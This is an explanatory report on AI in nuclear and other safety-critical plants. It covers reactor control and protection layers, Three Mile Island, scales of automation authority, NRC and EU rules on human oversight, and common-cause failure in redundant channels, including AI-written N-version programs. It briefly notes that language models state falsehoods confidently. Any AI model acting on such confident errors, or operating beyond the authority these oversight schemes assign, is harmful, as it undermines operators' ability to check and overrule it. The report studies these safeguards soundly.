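# When AI should hand decisions back to operators in nuclear and other safety-critical plants

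## How a plant is controlled and what AI does there now

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and refineries run processes that can kill people if they get out of control, so their designers split the work of running them between automatic equipment and trained operators. These plants are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it searches documents or forecasts how equipment will behave, and a little of it, so far in experiments, moves equipment. Any such system will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, and a person or another machine then has to take over the decision. A handover is the transfer of a decision, or of control itself, from the AI to the operator. When a handover should happen depends on what else in the plant can act, how quickly, and on what information.

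### Controllers, protection and crew

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at its working temperature. If the pressure drops too far, a film of steam can form over the fuel, and the fuel overheats because steam removes heat poorly. A tank called the pressuriser, which contains water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. Electric heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it.

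The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, trains people on one widespread version of this design. In its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, an ordinary automatic controller operates the heaters and the spray. It compares the measured pressure with a target and responds to the size of the gap, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers call this a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and plants of every kind also use it to control levels, flows and temperatures.

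A separate protection system compares measurements with fixed limits. Its only responses are to trip the reactor, meaning shut it down, and to start safety equipment such as emergency pumps. Several instruments measure each quantity, and according to the NRC manual's chapter on protection, each measuring channel has its own power supply, cable route and equipment rack. A trip on pressure needs two of four channels to agree, so one broken instrument can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. To trip the reactor, the system opens two breakers wired in series. Opening either one cuts the current to the motors that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core.

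The third part is the crew in the control room, who watch the displays and alarms, operate equipment by hand when they need to, and follow written procedures. In one version of the design, the protection system alone gives them about 100 alarm windows and 200 status lamps to watch.

Suppose coolant pressure starts to fall. The manual gives the following points in pounds per square inch of gauge pressure (psig).

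| Pressure (psig) | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2235 | Normal pressure; one bank of heaters cycles on and off to hold it | Automatic controller |
| 2220 | That bank stays on continuously | Automatic controller |
| 2210 | Three backup banks switch on | Automatic controller |
| Between normal and the trip point | A low-pressure alarm comes on in the control room | Crew |
| 1865 | The reactor trips | Protection system |
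| 1807 | Safety injection starts: pumps force water into the coolant system | Protection system |

If the cause is slight, the heaters make up the lost pressure. If water is escaping faster than the heaters can compensate, the pressure keeps falling. The alarm warns the operators that they may be outside a limit in the plant's licence, and they have until the pressure reaches 1865 psig to find and correct the cause. At that point the protection system trips the reactor, whether or not they have understood the problem. It trips the reactor sooner if the pressure is falling quickly.

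Measurements pass from the protection system to the ordinary controller through one-way devices called isolation amplifiers. An operator can turn a knob to set the controller's target anywhere from 1700 to 2500 psig. The heaters and spray will follow the new target, but the limit at which the reactor trips, or shuts down, stays at 1865 psig. A faulty controller, or an AI giving bad commands in its place, could disturb the pressure but could not move that limit. Operators do have one way to intervene in the protection system. Below 1915 psig, they may block the low-pressure signal for safety injection, because every planned cooldown would otherwise set it off. The block lifts automatically when the pressure rises again.

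Sometimes the pressure falls because a transmitter wrongly shows high pressure and the controller responds by spraying cool water into the pressurizer. An NRC examination scenario for operators at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina uses a failed pressure channel like this. The reactor operator has to recognise the failure quickly, close any relief valve that has opened, and take over the spray by hand, following a written procedure for that fault. The supervisor meanwhile checks which licence conditions now apply. The crew can take control back from the automatic controller, which uses no AI, because the fault is known and the steps were written down beforehand.

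After a trip, the crew turns to an emergency procedure, usually numbered E-0, which they enter based on signs they can see. One plant's version, in NRC files, lists a lit trip alarm, a rapid drop in the neutron reading and lights showing that the rods are at the bottom of the core. According to a guideline reproduced by the software firm Volian (2024), the procedure is meant to verify that the automatic protection responded properly, assess the state of the plant and pick the right recovery procedure. The crew can do all this without knowing at the outset what went wrong.

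That design came out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to bring it down, according to the NRC. The valve then stuck open, and coolant poured out through it. The operators had no instrument showing the water level in the core and no clear signal that the valve was open. Because the level in the pressurizer was high, they concluded that the core was covered and reduced the flow of cooling water. Part of the core melted. The regulator afterwards recommended procedures based on symptoms instead of specific causes, according to a plant lesson plan filed with the NRC (1990). The automatic shutdown had worked, but the crew misunderstood the state of the plant, and several of the AI tools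 that developers now propose for control rooms aim to help operators understand it.

### Three kinds of AI

The term AI covers systems with little in common, and a handover rule that suits one may be useless for another. It helps to sort them by their inputs and outputs.

Like a PID controller, a trained controller reads measurements and sends commands to equipment, but it learns its behaviour through training, often by trial and error in a simulation (reinforcement learning). Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, mentions one that learned to hold the level of a tank in a chemical plant where a PID controller would have been inadequate. Nuclear examples have mostly run on simulated reactors. A University of New Mexico report, *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), describes a simulated microreactor for which the operator chooses a power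 level and trained algorithms carry out the change. In one demonstration, students at Purdue University in Indiana started up the simulated reactor remotely.

A diagnostic or forecasting model also takes in measurements, but its output is an estimate of what is wrong or what a reading will be later. Purdue's small research reactor, PUR-1, has a digital twin, a computer model updated in real time with the reactor's sensor readings. The twin's predictions can inform the reactor's operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025). Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* reports that an algorithm researchers tested on the twin predicted, with 99% accuracy, changes in one indicator of how steadily the reactor was producing power. That figure covers a single indicator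 on one small reactor and does not measure how well such a model would recognise an accident.

A language-model assistant answers questions asked in ordinary words, usually with access to a set of documents. Its answer is text, such as a summary, a list of similar past events or a suggested plan. A language-model assistant or diagnostic model is advisory AI if it gives operators information or recommendations but does not move equipment itself.

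The technical difference between these systems affects how thoroughly they can be tested. Bye notes that machine-learning algorithms can, to a certain extent, be validated to give the same output for the same input, so engineers can treat them much like other software. Language models, by contrast, can state falsehoods confidently. Their developers may be pleased with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The first figure counts answers to questions and the second counts equipment failures, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

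### Which uses can affect the plant

Bye works at IFE, a Norwegian research institute that takes part in the long-running Halden programme on people and technology in control rooms. Bye's paper begins with the control loop, defined as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Process automation, such as the pressure controller, is at the centre of the loop. The next layer is the safety loop, which the protection system handles. Bye thinks this layer is not ready for AI, given that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment there. The control room is the layer outside that, with the operators inside the loop.

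Bye's scheme counts operators as part of the control loop, so an AI that advises them is in the loop too. An AI that filters alarms, suggests a diagnosis or steps through a procedure cannot operate a valve itself, but an operator who believes it may open or close one within a minute. Questions about trust, oversight and error therefore apply to it. If an AI adviser at Three Mile Island had told the crew that the core was covered, it would have done as much harm as the misleading level reading did. Bye's scheme also includes an AI that bypasses the control room and runs the plant directly, with operators able to interrupt. Bye says this might be acceptable for a remote or very small reactor where the worst case is mild, but expects ordinary industrial plants to keep needing human oversight.

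Maintenance, design work and the study of past events are outside the loop. The engineers who use AI for this work have time to check its answers before anyone acts on them, and regulators impose fewer requirements. A maintenance mistake can still leave a hidden fault that appears months later when someone needs the equipment, and Bye suspects that AI used in plant design could add similar faults.

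Whether a system is inside or outside the loop depends on how it is used. A language model that searches old event reports for an engineer's routine work is outside. If the same model advises control-room operators during a disturbance, Bye would have it meet the requirements for an advisory system inside the loop, even if its software is unchanged. A vendor's description of a product as "search" or "decision support" is therefore little help in classifying it without knowing who will read the output and how soon they will act on it.

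### What is in use in late 2026

Almost all the AI that American nuclear power plants have adopted is outside the control loop. The largest programme is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the California company Atomic Canyon built with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that NIVA became available in August 2026 to commercial plants that belong to those three industry bodies. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users in a six-month pilot.

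*Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the two parts of NIVA. One answers questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other finds past events at other plants that resemble a given problem, matching by meaning rather than by keywords. The search models behind both were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC records. Austin's (2026) EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, show a retrieval-based design, in which software first fetches relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The slides also carry a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output, which the reader still has to check.

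In October 2026 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces long passages of the report. "Operations" here largely means paperwork: finding records, preparing government filings, and looking up how someone solved a problem before. Nuclearn, a competing company, says it has more than 65 American partners and likens its product to a ChatGPT for nuclear. According to the magazine, the NIVA and Nuclearn models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The number of reactors that accepted the offer doesn't show how often staff use the tools, or for what.

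Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects that boundary to last. He does not see AI making decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, because of regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. NIVA's third tool, for troubleshooting, could bring AI closer to the control room, though not put it in command. The tool was still in development at the launch, with a pilot due later in 2026. Austin's slides describe its purpose as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. The tool would be inside the loop if a shift crew asked for such a plan while a pump was failing, but not if an engineer spent a day reviewing the plan.

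AI is also coming to training simulators. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes simulators of nuclear control rooms, announced in October 2026 that they would build AI into GSE's products. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that instructors will be able to describe a training scenario in plain language, get an automatic summary of trainees' performance, and set quizzes that adapt to each person. A mistake by this AI would affect a trainee rather than a reactor, but a wrong explanation of plant physics could mislead that trainee for years. Under the same agreement, Nuclearn plans a separate product that would use simulator data for "AI-assisted operator decision support". It would advise operators, as do research systems such as AROMA-GPT, which are still not in routine use at plants.

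One recent American project did control a real reactor. In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory (INL) announced that it and two universities had remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1 (INL, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The team first used an ordinary automatic loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran inside a simulation of the reactor's physics. Computers in Idaho calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia to the reactor in Indiana. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone on site moving a rod by hand.

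The reactor's own safety systems could override the model throughout, and the model could not change their limits, just as a pressure controller cannot move a trip limit. PUR-1 was also a relatively safe place to try this. It generates no electricity, has sixteen fuel elements and three control rods, and is cooled by natural circulation, so it needs no pump to carry heat away. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) notes that it was the first US reactor the NRC licensed to run on fully digital instruments and controls. This makes it unusually easy to connect to outside software. INL's announcement describes steady running with small corrections. It does not compare the trained model's performance with that of the ordinary loop, or report any test of what the model would do if a sensor failed or the reactor behaved in a way the simulation had not included.

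## Dividing authority between operators, automatic protection and AI

PUR-1's trained model could move a control rod by itself, within limits it could not change. NIVA only supplies text for people to read. Many of the tools that developers propose for control rooms would fall between the two, with the AI suggesting an action and an operator approving or cancelling it. These arrangements differ in who can stop an action, how long that person has, and what happens if nobody responds.

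### Five levels of authority

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-step scale of this kind in 1978. A five-step version is enough to show the differences. In the earlier example, a transmitter wrongly shows high pressure and sets off the spray. Suppose an AI detects that this reading disagrees with those from the other channels.

| Authority | What the AI does about the fault | Who can stop it | Time to stop it |
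|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that one pressure reading disagrees with the rest | The operator, by disregarding the message | Until the operator chooses to act on it |
| Recommends | Suggests closing the spray valve by hand | The operator, by declining | Until the operator chooses to act on it |
| Acts with consent | Prepares the command to close the valve and waits | The operator, by not approving | No deadline; the valve stays open until someone approves |
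| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the command, counts down, then sends it | The operator, by cancelling | The length of the countdown |
| Acts alone | Closes the valve and reports that it has done so | The operator, by switching to manual control afterwards | None before the valve moves |

At every level, the protection system still trips the reactor if the pressure falls to 1865 psig. This limits how long the crew can spend thinking, but a wrong decision about the spray does not by itself leave the plant unprotected.

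The largest change on the scale comes between consent and veto. An operator who is busy with another alarm, or unsure what to do, may not respond. The valve then stays open if the AI needs consent, but closes if the AI can act unless vetoed. Which is better depends on whether it is safe to do nothing. With the spray running and the pressure falling, delay makes things worse, so there is a case for letting the AI go ahead. If the AI were proposing to stop an emergency pump, delay would usually be safer, so the AI should need consent. A designer can therefore give the same AI different authority over different actions, for example by letting it reduce power on its own but requiring consent before it raises power.

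Published scales of automation often leave unclear whether the machine must wait for approval before it acts. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for nuclear plants: manual control, decision support, shared control, supervisory control and full automation. Under shared control, the operator and the machine both run the process, and the operator can override the machine when a defined trigger appears, such as a fault in the automation or the loss of a safety margin. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the process while a person monitors it and intervenes in an emergency or when the machine prompts them to. Neither definition specifies whether the machine needs approval, so a buyer who learns only that a product offers "shared control" still doesn't know what it will do if the operator doesn't respond.

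### Whether there is time to check the AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts AI systems into four regions by how much the AI decides for itself and how seriously its failure could affect safety or security. The paper is not binding guidance.

| | AI helps a person decide | AI decides, with a person supervising or with little human involvement |
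|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region three, such as AI that helps design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

Failures in regions three and four are similarly serious, but the regions differ in whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone or anything acts on it. In region three, an engineer can repeat a calculation or inspect a component before relying on the AI's answer. An undetected error could still be dangerous, so the regulators want a robust checking process. In region four, a person might be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly or on a more robust system limiting the damage if it fails.

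To check the AI's output, the crew has to notice it, find information that did not come from the AI, compare the two, and act on the result, all within the time available. In the pressure example, normal pressure is 370 psi above the trip point. The crew has about 37 minutes before the reactor trips if pressure is falling by 10 psi a minute, but less than two minutes if it is falling by 200 psi a minute.

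By this reasoning, an AI adviser that controls no equipment can still fall into region four. Operators could check its diagnosis against several instruments during a slow leak, but might have time only to accept or reject it during a fast one. The regulators do not apply their model to a single adviser in this way, but it follows from their distinction. A plant that classified the adviser once, on the basis that a person makes the final decision, would overlook this difference between slow and fast leaks.

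The seriousness of a failure can also be hard to predict. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. This looks low-risk because the turbine is not a safety system. But a turbine breakdown can trip the reactor, so if less maintenance leads to more breakdowns, the protection system has to work more often than its designers intended.

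For decades, protection systems have acted faster than any person could check them. The regulators class this as automation because the systems follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand. They use "autonomy" for a system that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. An engineer can examine every condition in which a fixed pressure limit will cause a trip, but nobody can list in advance every situation an autonomous system might meet or every way it might respond. Experience with automatic protection is therefore weak evidence that an AI would be safe in the same role.

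### What the law reserves for people

For existing American reactors, the main rules on control authority are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The June 2026 text, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, has four paragraphs that matter most here:

- **50.54(i)** With some exemptions, the company that holds the plant's licence may not let anyone manipulate the controls except a licensed operator or senior operator. "Controls" here means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down.
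- **50.54(j)** Other equipment that may affect power or reactivity may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.
- **50.54(x)** In an emergency, the company may depart from a condition of its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent.
- **50.54(y)** A licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve such a departure before it happens.

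While the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room.

These paragraphs do not mention AI. An operator who moves the control rods on an AI's recommendation complies with paragraph (i), because a licensed person still moves them. It is less clear whether an AI could move the rods itself. Paragraph (i) restricts who may use the controls, but it has never stopped the protection system from dropping the rods automatically, so it probably does not forbid an AI controller outright. A power plant would still have to satisfy the NRC that the design was safe.

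Paragraph (j) is easier to place on the scale of authority because it requires consent. Suppose an AI could change the turbine's output, which affects the reactor's power by changing how much heat the steam generators draw from it. If the AI announced a change and made it when a countdown ran out, it would be hard to argue that an operator who missed the message had known and consented.

The emergency rule leaves an AI the least room to decide. An AI could recommend breaking a licence condition if it found that this was the quickest way to cool the fuel, but it could not approve the departure. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may do so. The decision must be made quickly in a situation the licence did not provide for, and the law gives it to someone who is on shift and has passed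 an examination.

This wording could change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor requirements, from design approval through operation to decommissioning. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automation), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission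 proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Article 14 does not set a minimum time that people must have to intervene, and without one an override button may be of little use in a fast disturbance.

### Three Mile Island

Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a plant is safer when a person can overrule the machine, but at Three Mile Island in 1979 the operators overruled a machine that was responding correctly.

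About two minutes after the accident began, the pressure had fallen far enough for emergency pumps to start automatically and force water into the coolant system. The reactor needed this water because coolant was escaping through the stuck relief valve. A few minutes later the operators shut down one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other because they could see the water level in the pressuriser rising. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, since without steam at the top they would lose their normal means of controlling the pressure.

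Steam was forming elsewhere in the coolant system and water was moving up into the pressuriser towards the open valve, so the level there rose while the system as a whole lost water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on through the early stages.

At Three Mile Island, a rule about when the operators could stop the emergency injection pumps might have worked. Giving the operators the final say would not have helped, because they already had it, and requiring an AI to get their consent before acting would have helped only if the AI had persuaded them that they were wrong. Emergency procedures for Westinghouse reactors now limit when crews can reduce emergency injection. The crew must first check the pressuriser level and confirm that the coolant is safely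 below its boiling point, that the steam generators can remove heat and that the pressure is stable or rising. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level alone would have permitted the reduction, but the falling pressure would have ruled it out.

The accident is weaker evidence for leaving everything to automatic equipment. The relief valve was automatic too, and it failed to close. No automatic system stopped the leak, which lasted more than two hours, until a recently arrived supervisor had the crew close a second valve in the same line.

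The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) blames the control room's design and the crew's training. It cites the missing indications of coolant level and valve position, and the many alarms that were hard to tell apart. Those flaws explain why sensible people made the wrong choice, and better displays would have made it less likely. But the Society's account leaves out the decision to cut back the emergency pumps. Had the crew not done so, the core would probably have survived even if they had misunderstood the plant for some time. Restricting the authority to stop the pumps is a separate remedy from improving the displays, and it still works when a display is wrong in a way nobody expected.

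### The case for final human authority

The Society argues that people will remain necessary even in plants that could run fully automatically, because they will have to diagnose problems and manage safe shutdowns after events that the designers did not foresee. This argument applies more strongly to AI than to ordinary automation, since a trained model may also perform badly in conditions missing from its training data. The supervisor who stopped the leak at Three Mile Island illustrates the Society's point, having looked at the plant afresh and tried something that no automatic system had done.

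CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that it is still unclear how to reliably identify an AI's limitations and faults. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of an ordinary control circuit and recognise when it is malfunctioning, but they usually cannot see how a neural network reached its output. This is a reason to keep an operator who can refuse the AI's instructions, but it also makes the operator's job harder, because they have to decide when to refuse instructions without knowing the reason for them.

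The regulators also warn that when the AI is usually right, an operator may stop monitoring it closely and no longer be an effective backup. Researchers disagree about how far a higher degree of automation weakens people's ability to take over, but formal authority is clearly not enough by itself. The operator also needs to be paying attention and to have the right information and enough time.

These arguments don't require giving the operator unlimited power over the protection system. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs the company money and puts some strain on equipment, while turning off cooling that the fuel needs can destroy the core. It is therefore reasonable to make protective actions easy for people to start and hard for them to cancel. The case for this is stronger with an AI, because its developers cannot yet show how often it will be wrong. An AI could be allowed to request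 a shutdown but given no means of blocking one.

### Plants that need little from their operators

The NRC has built a similar arrangement into its newest rules, Part 53, which it published on 30 March 2026 as a way to license reactors of any type. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

Part 53 has a separate category, self-reliant-mitigation facilities, for plants whose safety does not depend on operators during an accident. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires the applicant to show that the plant meets its safety and risk limits without "credited" human action, meaning action that the safety analysis relies on. Credible human errors, including failures to act, must not be able to disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not create a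 need for manual operation. A plant can meet these criteria through its basic physics or through engineered protection against human mistakes. A reactor whose operators could stop essential cooling by misreading one water level, as happened at Three Mile Island, would not qualify.

The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires every Part 53 plant to let licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed. It also requires a direct indication of whether important relief valves are open. Even a self-reliant plant needs enough operators to monitor its reactors continuously, and engineers must be available to help them with situations their procedures and training do not cover.

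Operators at self-reliant plants are "generally licensed". The company trains and examines them under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names to the NRC each year. According to NRC's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, they must be able to interpret plant data, evaluate an emergency, shut the reactor down, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities. These duties are mostly supervision and communication, with very little manual operation of the plant.

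Part 53 gives automatic equipment somewhat more freedom than Part 50. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only licensed people may manipulate the controls, as before. A licensed person must monitor the plant when other equipment that can affect the reactor's power is operated, but that person's consent is no longer required. The monitoring requirement does not apply during load following, when a plant changes its output to match demand on the electricity grid. Load following is allowed if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits can immediately reject a demand that would threaten safety. An automated system may therefore be the only one able to reject such a demand. A licensed person must still approve any departure from the licence in an emergency.

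The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors. Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026) told the NRC's advisory committee in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* that a reactor could use the new rules if it held no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material and its design-basis accidents would expose people off the site to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). A reactor that could stay within that limit without any operator action would count as operator-independent and could use generally licensed operators. Otherwise, the NRC would examine and license each operator individually. The proposal also allows for remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 26 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

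One person watching a fleet of reactors would have less time for each, and a storm or a fault in shared software could cause several to need attention at once. A design in which the AI acts unless the operator vetoes it would be especially weak then, because the time limits for vetoing would run simultaneously. A design that reached a safe state without waiting for a human response would avoid this problem.

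Neither rule treats AI as a substitute for safety features. A plant is self-reliant under Part 53 because it can survive an accident without depending on a person, and this does not require the AI that runs it day to day to be especially reliable. If the AI fails, the operator has no deadline for taking over. This is a better basis for giving an AI wide authority than a promise that someone will be watching it.

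### A criterion for small reactors that still need people

Many small reactors may not meet such strict conditions. Mascherona and colleagues, of the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, point out that passive safety features cannot deal with every accident, so some designs will still need powered equipment or human action. They propose letting a plant move to a high level of automation only if the risk during the transfer of control between person and machine is acceptable. They consider this transfer a major hazard in its own right, citing a 2010 event at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant. A control rod's changeover from automatic to manual control was not properly completed, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

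One proposed test of whether a transfer of authority is acceptable comes mainly from British safety law. The designer first identifies the ways the transfer could go wrong, then applies established good practice to each, and adds safety margins and further layers of defence against unidentified causes. The company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further measure would far outweigh its benefit. The remaining risk must still be tolerable, and showing this may require a numerical analysis.

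To show what a designer would have to consider, the engineers examined how each possible control action could be unsafe. The machine might request a handover too late, or fail to detect that one is needed. The operator might take over without understanding the current state of the plant, or hand control back while the original problem was still present. This is a useful list of failures to design against, but the work is an argument and a hazard analysis, with no experiment. The engineers assumed from the start that AI is suitable for the job, and they did not specify what level of transfer risk would be low enough.

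It also leaves open whether the human or the machine should prevail when they disagree. Under shared control, the proposal makes the human the fallback in every case, yet its list of hazards includes a machine that fails to take control from a person during a phase that only the machine can handle safely. In such a phase, the human cannot be a safe fallback. A designer who accepted the criterion would still have to decide, for each phase and action, whether the operator could overrule the machine. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island show why the operator sometimes should not be able to.

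## Redundancy, diversity and independence when one channel is an AI

An operator or a second machine that can overrule an AI makes a plant safer only if it is right when the AI is wrong. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem long before AI, because a second shutdown system is of little use if it fails whenever the first one does. They rely on the principles of redundancy, diversity and independence.

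### Two channels that can each shut the reactor down

A channel is one complete path from measurement to decision. In the reactor described earlier, opening either of two breakers drops the control rods. Suppose channel A measures coolant pressure and opens one breaker if the pressure falls too low, and channel B can open the other.

If B is an exact copy of A, the system has redundancy, meaning more channels than it needs. If a transmitter in A breaks, B can still trigger a shutdown. But if both transmitters have the same manufacturing fault, or a technician calibrates both from the same wrong instructions, neither channel will open its breaker. When several channels fail from one shared cause, it is called a common-cause failure.

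Diversity means making the channels different in kind. Channel B could measure the pressure in the building around the reactor, which rises when coolant leaks out, and could use another maker's equipment. A flaw in A's design would then be less likely to exist in B. Independence means arranging the channels so that the failure of one neither causes nor predicts the failure of the other. This includes giving them separate power supplies and cable routes, since even very different channels will both fail if they depend on the same battery and it fails. Physical separation alone is not enough, because two copies of a channel in separate rooms still share every flaw in their design.

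Canada's regulator applied these principles to whole systems, requiring two independent and diverse shutdown systems in every power reactor, according to the US National Academies. In a 1996 draft guide, the regulator warned that this diversity could be compromised if both systems used software to do similar jobs, and it wanted designers to make the systems differ in other ways too.

### The beta factor

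Engineers use a number called the beta factor (β) to express how far a group of channels is from being independent. It is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. A handbook that the NRC publishes for risk analysts splits Q, the probability that a channel fails, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures of one channel alone, and the second covers failures of all of them together. For two channels, the probability that both fail is therefore:

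(1 − β)²Q² + βQ

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the channel to act. If the failures are independent, β is zero and both channels fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures are shared, β is 0.1. The first term is then 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001, so both channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands. This is about a hundred times the rate for independent failures, and shared failures account for more than 99% of it.

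| Design, where any one channel can shut the reactor down | All channels fail, if independent | All channels fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, each failing once in 2,000 demands | 1 in 4,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

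A third copy of a channel adds almost no protection when the copies share causes of failure. Halving β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from shared causes, would help the original two-channel system as much as making each channel fail half as often.

The beta-factor model is crude because it treats every shared failure as disabling the whole group, when a shared cause might disable only two channels out of three. The NRC therefore uses a separate factor in its own risk models for each number of channels that fail together. According to its handbook, the beta factor is still useful where information about shared failures is scarce, as it is for AI.

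Diverse equipment can have a larger beta factor than its designers expect. In 1998, the shaft packing failed on motor-driven and turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The two kinds of pump had similar packing. The handbook also warns that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Computer programs can share a mistake even when the people who wrote them never met, and such a mistake is harder to identify than a part shared by two pumps. Shared mistakes are a problem for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same requirements and the computer acts on the majority answer.

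Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

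Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Others remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. The common failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

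Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and found that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original requirements to 23 AI models from several companies and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same error. To find the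 smallest circle enclosing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. When two programs in different languages had both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in more than half of cases.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members shared those errors.

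### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

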